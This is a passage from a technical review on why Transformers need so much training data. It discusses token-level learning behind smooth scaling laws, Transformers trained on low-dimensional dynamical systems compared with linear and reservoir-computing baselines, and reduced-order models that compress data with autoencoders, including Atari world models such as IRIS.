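More direct evidence comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They followed the loss on individual tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Fifty of the runs varied the amount of training text from 1 billion to 35 billion tokens. For a typical token, the loss stayed level, dropped over a short stretch and levelled off again. The drops had similar shapes but came at very different points. Many tokens were learned early, and progressively fewer were learned later.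 The timing of the drops was enough to reproduce the smooth overall curve.

This supports the idea that a smooth curve can average over many steps. It does not establish what the steps are, and fitting a single S-shaped drop to each token will tend to find one. Wang and colleagues also measured the timing after training, so they explain the curve's shape but do not predict its exponent. They used the timings to train more on passages with many tokens that the model was about to learn, and the loss fell 11 percent faster. Language models may therefore appear to need more data partly because some text comes at the wrong point in training.

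### Whether the limit lies in the text or the learner

Of these accounts, only the one by Cagnetta and colleagues uses measured properties of real text to predict a data exponent that matches training runs, without fitting anything to the learning curve. The skills account would need an independent list of skills and their frequencies, which nobody has. Word frequencies are easy to measure but give the wrong exponent.

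Havrilla and Liao's manifold formula also matched their TinyStories runs without a fitted constant, but their exponent was about 0.15. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted 0.185 for the same stories and found values near it in most of their fits. The exponent must depend partly on factors such as how the researchers divided the text into tokens, how well they tuned the training and how much text they used, so a close match on one collection is weaker evidence for a theory than it seems.

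The accounts could also all be true. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula predicts when a token at a given distance becomes usable, but not how a network learns to use the tokens within its horizon. The error in using those tokens, which has exponent δ, might well depend on the dimension and smoothness of the network's internal representation. The manifold would then determine the overall rate of improvement whenever δ was the smaller exponent. A rare skill could also be one that depends on distant context. An experiment that changed the correlations in a text while keeping its measured dimension fixed would distinguish the theories better than another fit to TinyStories.

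If the horizon does determine how fast models improve with more data, part of the data requirement comes from language rather than from Transformers. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures may share the same exponent on a given text and differ only by a constant factor. That would fit Kim and colleagues' results, in which better training recipes reduced the text needed without visibly changing the slope.

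Another architecture gets a better scaling exponent than the Transformer on at least one artificial language. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, generated sentences by replacing a starting symbol with two others, then each of those with two more, and so on for four rounds. Each symbol had several equally likely replacements. The networks predicted the sixteenth token of each sentence from the first 15.

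On this task, a convolutional network's data exponent was twice the Transformer's. With 16 symbols and four possible replacements for each, the predicted exponents are 1 for the convolutional network and 1/2 for the Transformer, and the training curves matched them. At these exponents, cutting the excess loss to a hundredth takes 100 times as much data with the convolutional network and 10,000 times as much with the Transformer. A weaker built-in assumption can therefore increase the data needed by more than a constant factor.

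The difference comes from how the networks find the hidden symbols. The same replacement rules apply at every position, and a convolutional network shares its weights across positions, so once it has learned a rule in one place it can apply it everywhere. It can then relate the final token to the recovered symbols, which correlate with that token more strongly than the raw tokens do. The Transformer's learning curve matched a strategy that uses only the raw tokens. When Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues let a convolutional network have different weights at each position, it started well but then slowed to the Transformer's rate, so looking only at nearby tokens was not enough to sustain the faster learning.

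Cagnetta and colleagues had also matched the convolutional network to the problem, with one layer for each round of replacement and filters exactly two symbols wide. Real sentences have no such fixed shape, and the researchers caution that the advantage may not carry over to natural language. They take the result as a sign that some undiscovered architecture or training method might learn from text with a larger exponent than today's models.

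## Transformers trained on low-dimensional dynamical systems

Simple physical systems are a good test of the low-dimensional argument because their equations show how many variables each system has, and researchers can train a small Transformer from scratch on data from them.

Many of these systems settle into a set of states called an attractor, which often has far fewer dimensions than the full state space. For example, a pendulum clock ends up in the same repeating swing wherever it starts, so its attractor is a closed loop in the plane of angle and velocity. On a chaotic attractor, the motion never repeats and nearly identical states move apart exponentially, so exact forecasts eventually fail. However, a network that has learned the right short-term rule can still reproduce the overall pattern of motion.

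### Takens' theorem and the window of past values

Sensors seldom record the whole state, but successive readings can supply what is missing, as pairs of frames did for the filmed pendulum. Takens' theorem extends this idea to other systems. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025) states the theorem for a smooth system without randomness. If the attractor has dimension d, then 2d + 1 equally spaced readings of almost any single variable are enough to identify the state.

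Using 2d + 1 readings gives the attractor enough dimensions to avoid crossing itself. A looping curve drawn on paper often crosses itself, and the crossing point then represents two different states with different futures. In three dimensions, a slight nudge separates the two strands. Three readings are therefore enough for a curve (d = 1), and five for a two-dimensional surface.

The theorem suits Transformers because their input is a window of past values. It implies that a few tokens can contain everything needed to predict the next one, and that the possible windows lie on a d-dimensional surface however long they are. It doesn't give how many training windows a network needs to learn the prediction. The rebuilt surface may also be tightly folded, which makes the function on it harder to learn.

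Duthé and colleagues tested these ideas on Transformers with one layer and one attention head. One test used the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-variable system that settles into a loop. Given five successive positions and no velocities, the Transformer predicted the next position far better than a feedforward network given only the latest position. Most of that advantage came from having several positions as input. A polynomial formula fitted to past readings did about as well as a Transformer without positional encodings, though worse than one with them. When both networks were given position and velocity, the feedforward network matched the Transformer.

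A window can also be too short. The state of two masses joined by springs consists of two positions and two velocities. A Transformer given only one mass's position failed to recover the system's two vibration frequencies from three readings but recovered both from four.

Width, the number of entries in each token's vector, also affects performance. Duthé and colleagues simulated a chemical reaction spreading along a line, whose long-term states form a two-dimensional surface, and gave the network five readings from one point on the line. Networks of width two trained unreliably, and some did worse than the feedforward network. Networks of width three worked best. Duthé and colleagues suggest that the narrower network had to unfold the surface and compress it in the same step.

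For water or air flowing past a cylinder, they counted at most three dimensions: two for the repeating pattern of eddies and one for the Reynolds number, which determines the flow regime. Five to seven readings from one point were enough, and longer windows helped little.

None of these experiments varied the amount of data. The oscillator data came from 1,500 simulations of about 65 steps each, or nearly 100,000 readings in total, but a much smaller set might have been enough.

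### A Transformer with 506 parameters

Alcalde, Widhalm and Yılmaz (2026), in *Time-Delayed Transformers for Data-Driven Modeling of Low-Dimensional Dynamics*, stripped the architecture down to one attention layer with one head. Their time-delayed Transformer attaches a time index to each past reading, passes each reading through the same small feedforward network g, and predicts

next reading = x_t + Σ a_j · V · g(x_j, j)

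Here x_t is the latest reading, the sum runs over the window, V is a learned matrix, and the attention weights a_j depend on how the latest reading compares with reading j. The network uses the same g and V for every reading, so a longer window adds no parameters. With 100 hidden units, it has 506 parameters for one measured variable and 928 for three.

Alcalde and colleagues compared a transformer with two simpler models that take the same window of past readings as input. The linear model multiplies each past reading by a fixed coefficient, and least squares gives the best coefficients directly. The feedforward model applies one nonlinear function to each reading and adds up the results without attention weights. All three models learned from short runs of consecutive readings.

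| Test | Training data | Linear | Feedforward | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave, error | 10 bursts | 9 × 10^−14 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Airfoil lift, error | 5,000 bursts from 14 simulations | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.094 |
| Airfoil drag, error | 5,000 bursts from 14 simulations | 0.0061 | 0.0144 | 0.0079 |
| Lorenz system, switches between lobes (true average 28.6) | 5,000 bursts from 900 simulations | 0.4 | 8.4 | 27.6 |

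The airfoil simulations show a gust striking a wing section at different angles, and the response is nearly linear. In one favourable run the Transformer's lift error was 0.020, the same as the linear model's, but its average over five random starts was almost five times higher. At angles beyond the training range, the linear model's best lift error was lower than the Transformer's.

The Lorenz system, a three-variable model of air convection from 1963, is chaotic. Its state circles one of two lobes and switches between them irregularly. The networks' input was three past readings of just one of the variables. The attractor's dimension is slightly above two, so Takens' theorem guarantees success only with six readings, but three were enough for the Transformer to get the average number of switches nearly right. The spread in the number of switches across runs, however, was more than three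 times the true value.

In their last test, Alcalde and colleagues reduced a reaction–diffusion simulation to three numbers per snapshot and trained on 2,000 bursts. The Transformer followed the oscillations over a long period, while the linear model's predictions died away. Other random initializations gave visibly worse forecasts.

The Lorenz result is good evidence that a Transformer can learn a smooth chaotic system from a modest dataset. The 5,000 bursts contain 20,000 readings and together cover about 2,500 oscillations. The result is weaker evidence that attention helps, because the feedforward model used for comparison adds separate functions of each reading and so cannot represent an effect that depends on the product of two readings. An ordinary feedforward network that took in the whole window at once would have been a stronger baseline, and the comparison did not include a recurrent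 network.

### Losing to linear forecasters

The sine wave shows how a Transformer can lose on an easy problem. Successive readings at spacing Δ obey

x_(t+1) = 2·cos(Δ)·x_t − x_(t−1)

exactly, so the linear model has only two coefficients to find. The Transformer has to approximate the same rule with a nonlinear network and a less reliable training method.

Sometimes a transformer fails because of its architecture, and more data would not help. Softmax attention weights are always positive, so a single head with no feedforward network can't add one past reading and subtract another. Duthé and colleagues showed this with a mass on a spring. With a stiff spring, both coefficients in the exact rule for the next reading were negative, and the head learned the motion by flipping the sign of its output. With a softer spring, the coefficients had opposite signs, and a single head failed to learn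 the motion, but a model with two heads learned it.

One-layer linear models also beat several much larger, specialised Transformers at forecasting on nine everyday datasets, including electricity use, weather and road traffic, in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers then tested whether the Transformers had lacked data by training two of them on about 12,300 hours of traffic measurements and again on one year, or 8,760 hours. In most cases the errors were lower with the shorter record.

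That counts against a severe shortage of data, but the test is weak because it removed only 29 percent of the record. With a data exponent of 0.3, removing that much would raise the excess error by about 11 percent, and differences between the two years could easily hide an increase of that size.

Later work closed much of the gap by changing the model or its training. In *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2023), Nie, Nguyen and colleagues made each token a patch of consecutive readings instead of a single moment. Their Transformer generally beat the linear models, with its clearest gains mostly on the larger datasets. In *SAMformer* (2024), Ilbert, Odonnat and colleagues created an artificial forecasting problem with a linear solution. A small Transformer could represent this solution but did not find it with ordinary training. It did much better with a training method that favours parameter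 values where small changes barely affect the loss. As with the image Transformers, a better model or training method removed part of the apparent need for more data.

### Reservoir computing on a thousandth of the data

The strongest evidence against the low-dimensional claim comes from *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, which compares Transformers with reservoir computers. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and never change. In this study it held 400 to 1,000 units. At each step their activities r change according to

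r_new = (1 − c)·r + c·tanh(W·r + W_in·x + w_p·(p + p_0))

where x is the system's current state and p is an outside condition, such as the load on a power grid. W, W_in and w_p are the fixed random connections, and c and p_0 are fixed settings. The function tanh keeps each unit's response between −1 and 1.

The units' activities combine past inputs in many nonlinear ways, with older inputs having less influence. Training only finds the weights that turn these activities into a prediction of the next state, which takes a single regression. With 900 units and three variables, there are 2,700 trained parameters. To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own predictions as input.

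The main tests covered a three-species food chain, a four-variable power system and the Ikeda map (a two-variable model of light in a laser cavity). The researchers looked for the smallest training set that gave accurate forecasts over many steps. Reservoir computers typically needed 1,000 to 10,000 points, and Transformers about a million. Even then, the Transformers' forecast errors were 4 to 13 times as large, and training took about an hour and a half, compared with a second or two for the reservoir computers.

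How much these figures damage the low-dimensional claim depends on whether the Transformer was a good one for the job:

- It had at least a million parameters. The time-delayed Transformer reproduced much of the Lorenz system's behaviour with 506.
- One training recipe served all three systems. The researchers tried four network sizes and kept the one with the best short-term forecasts. For the reservoir computers, an automatic search tuned the settings to each system, and the chosen settings differed widely. The share of possible connections that were present, for example, ranged from 0.4 to 71 percent.
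- Its window held up to 512 points, about ten oscillations, even though each point contained every variable. The latest point and the outside condition already determine the next state, so the network had to learn from data to disregard the other 511.

The long window probably explains much of the Transformer's need for data, because it makes the model process relations that the problem does not contain. A reservoir computer also has access to the past, but its memory fades by design. However, the study reports orders of magnitude instead of learning curves, and it does not separate the effects of window length, model size and training recipe. The result is evidence that an ordinary Transformer can be very inefficient on a low-dimensional problem, but it does not establish that Transformers in general need a million points.

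### Fifty points per cycle

The million-point count also overstates how much of the two continuous systems' behavior the Transformer's training data covered. Each oscillation of the food chain or the power system contains about 50 points, so a million points cover about 20,000 oscillations. The reservoir computers' 1,000 to 10,000 points cover 20 to 200 oscillations.

Smoothness makes neighbouring points nearly redundant. Recording the same run ten times as finely would make the dataset ten times larger without showing any new behaviour. Havrilla and Liao's theorem assumes independent samples, so it doesn't apply to a raw count of such points. In *Transformer Learning of Chaotic Collective Dynamics in Many-Body Systems*, Jang and Chern (2026) cut one long series into overlapping windows and treat each window as an independent example. By that method, a series of 10,000 readings provides 9,901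 windows of length 100, although only 100 windows of that length fit in the series without overlapping.

Fine sampling also means that a network learns less from each prediction. If a sine wave is sampled at 50 points per cycle, extending the straight line through the previous two points predicts the next one with an error of at most 1.6 percent of the wave's amplitude. A network can therefore reach a low loss by learning to continue a line, and it learns the rule that governs the system only from the small errors that remain. Alcalde and colleagues avoided much of this problem by keeping only every sixteenth point of their Lorenz simulations.

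Smoothness helps a learner generalise from each example to its neighbours, so those neighbours add little to the dataset. The low-dimensional argument predicts that a few examples are enough if they are well spread across the attractor. This prediction doesn't extend to a short, finely sampled recording, which may cover only a small part of the attractor.

Redundancy in the data does not, however, explain the Transformer's disadvantage against reservoir computing. Both methods used the same spacing, so the ratio of 100 to 1,000 is the same whether the data are counted in cycles or points. The Ikeda map also moves in discrete jumps, so its data cannot be redundant because of a finely sampled oscillation.

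### Forecasting a collapse

Predicting the collapse in the title is a different task from forecasting. In the food chain, the three populations fluctuate chaotically as long as the environment's carrying capacity, K, stays below 0.99976. Above that value, they fluctuate for a while and then the predator dies out. The researchers trained the models on K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 and had them predict what happens at K = 1. The reservoir computer predicted fluctuations followed by a collapse, while the Transformer predicted that the fluctuations would never end.

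The researchers then raised K step by step until each model predicted a collapse. They trained 50 models of each kind and started each from 20 points, for 1,000 runs per system. A fourth system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation for flame fronts, describes a whole field instead of a few variables, and its chaos changes into a travelling wave.

| System | Transformer forecast error | Reservoir forecast error | Transformer runs predicting collapse | Reservoir runs predicting collapse |
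|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 0.026 | 0.002 | 38% | 100% |
| Power system | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Ikeda map | 0.219 | 0.055 | 0% | 100% |
| Flame-front equation | – | – | 30% | 94% |

The researchers' claim that Transformers never predicted a collapse is too strong for the food chain, where Transformers sometimes succeeded. But they predicted the collapse far too late, at an average K of 1.15. That is above the upper end of the training range by eight times the range's width, whereas the true threshold is above it by only half the width.

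Training on more varied data did not help Transformers predict the collapse. The researchers retrained them on 27 values of K for the food chain, 21 load values for the power system and 31 settings for the Ikeda map, over similar ranges. The new models forecast well within those ranges but still missed the collapse beyond them. Models pretrained on many other systems also missed it.

This failure provides little evidence about the manifold argument, whose theorems assume that test and training examples come from the same source. Here K = 1 lies outside the training range and the collapsed state never appears in the training data, so a model's prediction at K = 1 depends on its inductive bias. The researchers suggest that the reservoir computer has an advantage because it is itself a dynamical system whose long-term behaviour can change abruptly as K varies. This explanation is heuristic,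 and they did not test it separately.

### Learning chaos from calm data

Transformers can sometimes extrapolate in this way. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026), a study from September, trained Transformers with 8,304 parameters on the logistic map, a simple model of population growth:

x_next = r·x·(1 − x)

When r is between 2 and 3, x settles on a single value. As r rises above 3, x cycles through two values, then four, then eight, with the doublings coming closer together until the motion turns chaotic. The networks were trained only on r between 2 and 3. When their predictions were fed back to them as inputs at higher r, they produced a similar cascade. In one trained network, the researchers confirmed seven doublings, up to a cycle of 128 values. The gaps between the last doublings shrank by a factor of 4.6687, against a theoretical limit of 4.6692. The cascade was slightly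 shifted, with the first doubling at r = 2.97 instead of 3.

Part of this success came from the network's bias toward a simple shape where the data left the curve undetermined. That bias happened to suit the logistic map, whose curve has a rounded peak like a parabola's. When the researchers trained the same architecture on a family of curves with flatter, fourth-power peaks, it still learned a parabola-like peak and produced only one of the doublings in a period-doubling cascade.

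Each network was trained on about 10 million fresh trajectories over 20,000 training steps, and most trajectories were only a few time steps long. In one closely followed run, no doubling had appeared after a million trajectories, and three had appeared after two million. A polynomial fitted to about 33,000 trajectories reproduced the long-run behaviour outside the training range far more accurately than the networks did. The polynomial can express the logistic rule exactly, but it also did far better on a sine-shaped map, which it can only approximate. A feedforward network of similar size, trained on the same stream of data as the Transformer, was slightly better on the logistic map and somewhat worse on the sine map. Attention therefore did not cause the need for so much data here, since the feedforward network needed it too.

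These results don't overturn the collapse study, because the setups differ. The successful networks predicted from a single past state and received r as a separate token. Their training trajectories also started from points across nearly the whole range of x, so only r was outside the training range. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* used long runs that stay mostly on the attractor. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* notes that a matched comparison would use the same network, parameter budget, training samples, optimiser and window.

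The same study includes a cleaner test of which data matter when the amount is fixed. Each Transformer was trained on 512 trajectories of the Lorenz system, 131,072 steps in all, and only the range of one parameter, ρ, differed. All the networks then had to predict the chaotic motion at ρ = 28 and 32. Networks trained only on ρ below 1, or only between 1 and 13.9, never produced sustained switching between the system's two lobes. A network trained between 13.9 and 24.1 produced it in all eight test runs, and so did one whose trajectories came from all three ranges. In the highest range, trajectories can wander between both lobes for a long time before they settle, so the training data include much of the motion that becomes permanent at higher ρ.

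## Compressing the data before the Transformer sees it

A pendulum or a Lorenz system has only a few variables, but a camera or a fluid simulation records thousands of numbers at every moment. Engineers often compress each observation to a few numbers and train the sequence model on those. The low-dimensional-manifold argument implies that a Transformer trained this way should need less data.

### Encoder, predictor and decoder

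*Learning Control-Affine Reduced-Order Models via Autoencoders* (Mjalled and Mönnigmann, 2026) describes the usual procedure. An encoder turns the observation x_k at time step k into a short vector z_k, whose entries are called latent variables. A predictor, which can be a Transformer, estimates the next latent vector from the earlier ones. A decoder turns that estimate into a full observation.

The encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. For n observations, its loss is

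(1/n) · Σ ‖x_k − decoder(encoder(x_k))‖²

Training the autoencoder needs no labels, and the observations can come in any order. Engineers then usually freeze the autoencoder, encode the whole dataset and train the predictor on the latent vectors alone.

An older method, proper orthogonal decomposition (POD), writes each observation as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, chosen to minimize the squared error. Bonneville, He and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of Latent Space Dynamics Identification Algorithms*, note that POD saves the computation needed to train an autoencoder but can be less accurate, especially when structures travel through the flow. Because the patterns don't move, POD needs many of them to describe a moving eddy.

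The β-variational autoencoder, or β-VAE, adds noise and a penalty. For each latent variable i, its encoder produces a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i. During training, the decoder receives a random value drawn from that distribution, and the loss becomes

mean squared reconstruction error + (β/2) · Σ (μ_i² + σ_i² − 1 − ln σ_i²)

The penalty is zero when a variable has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input, in which case it carries no information. Encoding a value more precisely increases the penalty. For example, a variable with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 adds 2.3β to the loss. The network therefore uses a latent variable only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. Storing the same information in two variables incurs the penalty twice, which favours variables that are nearly uncorrelated.

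This could help a predictor because the predictor doesn't have to forecast the same quantity twice, and the variables have similar scales, so none dominates the squared error. The noise also forces the decoder to give similar outputs for nearby latent vectors, which makes the latent space smoother. But uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. For example, the sine and cosine of a rotating angle are uncorrelated over a full turn, but a predictor needs both to determine the angle.

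### Flow past two plates

Solera-Rico, Sanmiguel Vila and colleagues (2023), in *β-Variational autoencoders and transformers for reduced-order modelling of fluid flows*, tested this combination on simulations of two-dimensional flow past two flat plates. Each snapshot contains two velocity components at each point of a 300 by 98 grid, or 58,800 numbers.

They began with a slow, periodic flow and 1,000 snapshots. Two latent variables kept 97.5 percent of the energy in the velocity fluctuations, and two POD patterns kept 98.4 percent. When they allowed more latent variables, the penalty in the β-VAE still left only two in use. Two is a suitable number because a repeating flow traces a closed loop, which has one dimension but needs two coordinates to draw.

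The main test was a faster, chaotic flow with 150,000 snapshots. They trained on the first 135,000 and kept the rest for testing.

| Compression | Energy kept, training snapshots | Energy kept, new snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, 10 latent variables | 82.0% | 61.6% |
| β-VAE, 20 latent variables | 89.8% | 80.1% |
| POD, 20 patterns | 64.4% | – |

POD would have needed 69 patterns to match the larger β-VAE on the training data. With low values of β, the β-VAE reconstructed the training snapshots well but new snapshots poorly. With β = 1, it did badly on both. An autoencoder without the penalty also failed to generalise. Solera-Rico and colleagues compared the encoders by how well they reconstructed the flow, so the results don't show how much uncorrelated variables help a Transformer predict.

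They then trained a Transformer to predict the next latent vector from the previous 64, and compared it with an LSTM and a Koopman model, which combines a linear rule with nonlinear forcing terms. All the models' predictions diverged from the true trajectory after several steps, as expected in a chaotic system. Their short-term errors were similar, and the Transformer's error was among the slowest to grow.

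The models differed more clearly in their long-run behaviour. Solera-Rico and colleagues recorded the second and third latent variables each time the first rose through zero, then compared each model's cloud of points with the true one. The Koopman model drifted towards a regular oscillation and missed much of the variety. The LSTM reproduced the true cloud well, and the Transformer did even better. The Transformer had about 159,000 parameters, a third as many as the LSTM.

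But the winning Transformer used a simplified mechanism called easy attention. A Transformer with standard attention did so much worse that it was left out of the main comparison. The result is therefore good evidence for this design on this flow, but weaker evidence for Transformers in general.

Compression also limited the accuracy of the forecasts. The complete system captured 78.1 percent of the energy of unseen flows one time unit ahead, where a time unit is the time the incoming flow takes to travel the length of one plate. Encoding and decoding a new snapshot without any forecasting kept only 80.1 percent, so nearly all of the short-term error came from the autoencoder. Ten time units ahead, the system captured 64.6 percent, so by then forecasting accounted for a large part of the loss.

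The dataset of 135,000 snapshots is large, but the snapshots are far from independent because successive ones are only a fifth of a time unit apart. Solera-Rico and colleagues also trained predictors on every fifth snapshot. With 20 latent variables, the predictors generally did better on the thinned data, and the Transformer was the least sensitive to the change. This fits the earlier point about finely sampled recordings. The comparison doesn't test how much data the method needs, because the thinned data covered the same stretch of time and each prediction reached five times as far ahead.

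### Reduced-order models in 2025 and 2026

Engineers call such compressed simulators reduced-order models and build them mainly to save computing time. Bonneville and colleagues report models that run up to thousands of times faster than the original simulation, with errors of a few percent. But we can infer little from this speedup about how many simulations a model needs for training.

Granger, Nadiga and colleagues put a Transformer in a different part of the system in *Linear and Nonlinear Latent-Space Reduced-Order Models for the Rayleigh-Taylor Instability* (August 2026). They modelled the turbulent mixing that begins when a heavy fluid lies on top of a lighter one, using 484 simulations, each on a grid of more than two billion points. Before training any network, they averaged over each horizontal layer, which left six profiles that vary only with height and time. They also rescaled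 the profiles to remove the known growth of the mixing layer. Most of the reduction in size therefore came from knowledge of the physics.

A Transformer-based encoder then reduced the profiles to four latent variables z, which had to follow the linear rule

dz/dt = A·z

Granger and colleagues fitted a separate matrix A for each simulation. They trained another network to predict A and the starting values from four numbers describing the initial disturbance. Versions with two or eight latent variables were only slightly worse.

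They compared this with a model that does the reverse, compressing the data linearly with POD and using a nonlinear network to predict the changes over time. That network has 3,294 parameters, and its predicted profiles were off by about 2 to 6 percent on average. The two models were about equally accurate. Making the first model's latent rule nonlinear too did not seem to improve it much. A flow that looks complicated can therefore follow a simple rule in the right coordinates, but the encoder has to learn those coordinates.

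Researchers disagree about whether to train the encoder and the predictor together. Mjalled and Mönnigmann argue for joint training when the latent rule must take a particular form, because an autoencoder trained alone may preserve features that help reconstruction but not prediction. Özalp, Nóvoa and Magri (2025), in *Real-time forecasting of chaotic dynamics from sparse data and autoencoders*, train the two separately because, they say, joint training takes more computation and has not produced better forecasts.

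Özalp and colleagues also point out that models built on autoencoders often become unstable over long forecasts of chaotic systems and drift into physically impossible states. A decoder learns to handle only latent vectors like those in its training data, so small prediction errors can produce vectors it can't decode usefully. To address this, the researchers keep correcting the forecast with new sensor readings. Neither study tests how much data a Transformer needs, because Özalp and colleagues use a reservoir computer as the predictor, and Mjalled and Mönnigmann use ordinary networks that are easier to control.

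### Two hours of Atari

Game-playing agents provide a stricter test because the Atari 100k benchmark limits their data. An agent may take 100,000 actions in each of 26 video games, which is about two hours of play per game, or 400,000 frames (*From Observations to Events*, 2026). Without this limit, researchers usually train Atari agents for 50 million steps.

Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, built an agent called IRIS for this benchmark. Its autoencoder turns each frame into a small number of tokens by using a convolutional network to produce several vectors, then replacing each vector with the closest entry in a learned table. The Transformer uses the tokens of past frames and the actions taken to predict the next frame's tokens, the reward and whether the game has ended.

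The autoencoder and the Transformer together form a world model, a learned simulator of the game. IRIS plays the real game to collect frames, uses them to update both networks, and then trains the part of the agent that chooses actions entirely in the simulator. This simulated play can run to millions of trajectories without using up any of the two hours of real play.

The benchmark rescales scores so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. IRIS averaged 1.046, compared with 0.616 for the best earlier method that did not search through possible future moves. It beat the human score in 10 of the 26 games.

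Boxing raised IRIS's mean score considerably. IRIS scored 5.8 times the human level on this scale in that game, and without it the mean would be about 0.85. Its median was below 0.3. EfficientZero, a 2021 agent that, unlike IRIS, searches ahead and has no Transformer, averaged 1.943 with a median of 1.090 under the same two-hour limit. So a Transformer can learn a useful simulator from two hours of play, but IRIS was not the most data-efficient approach available.

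IRIS's failures depended more on what its two hours of play contained than on how complicated the images were. To leave the first level of Frostbite, a player must build an igloo and then return to it, a long sequence that rarely happens by chance. The world model saw too little of the later levels to simulate them, and IRIS reached less than 5 percent of human performance. Low-dimensional data doesn't help an agent with parts of a game it has never visited. Krull has more varied levels, but the player moves between them often, and IRIS set a record on that game.

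IRIS's autoencoder learned from the same frames as its Transformer, so the two-hour limit includes the encoder's data. Outside data may still have influenced the autoencoder indirectly, because its loss has a perceptual term, and such terms usually compare images using a network already trained on photographs.

Compression had a drawback in this case too. Micheli and colleagues found that games with small but important details were hard to simulate, and that using more tokens per frame improved the results but required more computing. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) describes a later design in which the Transformer predicts tokens for what changes between frames, rather than for the whole picture each time.

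#### The same game with and without compression

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two world models that don't use a Transformer. DIAMOND, from 2024, predicts the pixels of the next frame with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adapts DIAMOND to work on latent variables and keeps the rest of the setup as similar as possible. Its encoder reduces each frame from 12,288 numbers to 1,024.

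With the same two hours of play, the compressed model scored an average of 1.450 and DIAMOND 1.459, both well above IRIS but below EfficientZero. Compression cut the training time from 98 hours to 38 on the same type of processor but did not raise the average score. If compression greatly reduced the need for data, we would expect the compressed model to have a clear lead with so little data.

The averages hide differences between games. The compressed model improved most on DIAMOND in games where DIAMOND was weak, particularly shooting games with many possible actions, and did worse in games where DIAMOND was already strong. Lim and colleagues reported the better of two training settings for each game, so a difference of 0.009 doesn't show that either model is better.

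The way the encoder was trained mattered a good deal. In tests on five games, the best version trained its encoder to make the next latent vector easy to predict. The worst used a separately trained autoencoder, which is standard in fluid modelling and close to what IRIS does. An encoder trained only to reconstruct images uses its few latent numbers to represent whatever fills the most pixels, so it can miss small objects such as a ball or a bullet.

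Training on less data can also take a lot of computing. Lim and colleagues list 168 hours of processor time, or one week, for a single IRIS run on two hours of play.

### The encoder's share of the data

When observations are compressed before a Transformer sees them, the data used to train the encoder should count toward the data the method needs. In the flow past two plates, the encoder and decoder had 2.1 million parameters, about 13 times as many as the Transformer, and learned from all 135,000 full snapshots. They still did noticeably worse on new snapshots than on the ones they were trained on, which suggests that the autoencoder, at least, would have benefited from more varied data.

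In theory, a good encoder can reduce only the ambient dimension, which is a multiplying factor in Havrilla and Liao's bound. It leaves the intrinsic dimension unchanged, and therefore the bound's rate. Compressing 58,800 numbers to 20 shrinks the ambient dimension almost 3,000-fold for the predictor, but the encoder still has to learn from all 58,800.

The factor also probably matters less in practice. Pope and colleagues found that their networks needed hardly any more examples when the images were larger. But the larger images only contained copies of existing pixels, whereas real measurements contain noise and irrelevant detail, so compressing them might help more.

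Even a few latent variables can be hard to predict. Three are enough for chaos, as in the Lorenz system. An encoder may make prediction harder by giving the same latent vector to two flows that later develop differently. A window of past latent vectors can often distinguish the two flows, by the reasoning behind Takens' theorem, but the predictor then has to learn a more complicated function.

Popov and Zanetti (2023), in *Small-data Reduced Order Modeling of Chaotic Dynamics through SyCo-AE*, reduced a 40-variable model of the atmosphere, whose attractor has a dimension of about 27, to 28 latent variables. They trained on 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 points. With 100 points, every method did badly. With 500 or 1,000, an ordinary autoencoder and predictor gave useful forecasts for about two days before diverging. With 5,000, the forecasts were useful for five or six days.

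A version that confined the latent vectors to the surface of a sphere stayed stable with 500 points. Both versions compressed the data to 28 numbers, so the reduction in data came from the added constraint. It works as an inductive bias by forcing the forecast to stay within a bounded region, as a chaotic system does.

| Study | Training data | Varied the amount of data? | Compared with uncompressed data? | Transformer as predictor? |
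|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solera-Rico and colleagues | 135,000 snapshots | only the spacing | no | yes |
| Micheli and colleagues | 100,000 actions per game | no | no | yes |
| Popov and Zanetti | 100 to 5,000 points | yes | no | no |
| Lim and colleagues | 100,000 actions per game | no | yes | no |
| Granger and colleagues | part of a set of 484 simulations | no | no | no, as encoder |

None of these studies trained a Transformer on different amounts of data both with and without compression, so the claim that compression reduces the data needed is mostly an inference from the low-dimensional-manifold argument. IRIS shows that an autoencoder and a Transformer can learn together from limited gameplay, but it does not show that a Transformer trained on raw frames would have needed more. Nobody is likely to run that exact comparison on video, because treating every pixel as a token would make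 the sequences far too long for attention.

Researchers could fairly test whether compression reduces the data needed by using a smaller system, with a few hundred variables. They could train the same Transformer on raw and on compressed measurements, using several amounts of data and counting the encoder's training data in the total. Compression looks most promising for saving data when single snapshots are plentiful but long recordings are scarce. An autoencoder can learn from snapshots in any order, which would leave the few recordings for the Transformer.

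## Small datasets that rest on earlier pretraining

Many Transformers that succeed with small datasets had already been trained on other data. The data behind each of these results includes both the examples for the new task and everything the network processed before it, so counting only the new examples can make the dataset look small. The same can happen on a smaller scale when a predictor uses an encoder that was already trained on plenty of data.

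### Fine-tuning and in-context learning

A pretrained network can learn a new task by fine-tuning, which adjusts its parameters further, or by in-context learning, which leaves them unchanged. In in-context learning, the user puts examples of the task in the network's input, followed by the case to predict, and attention relates that case to the examples.

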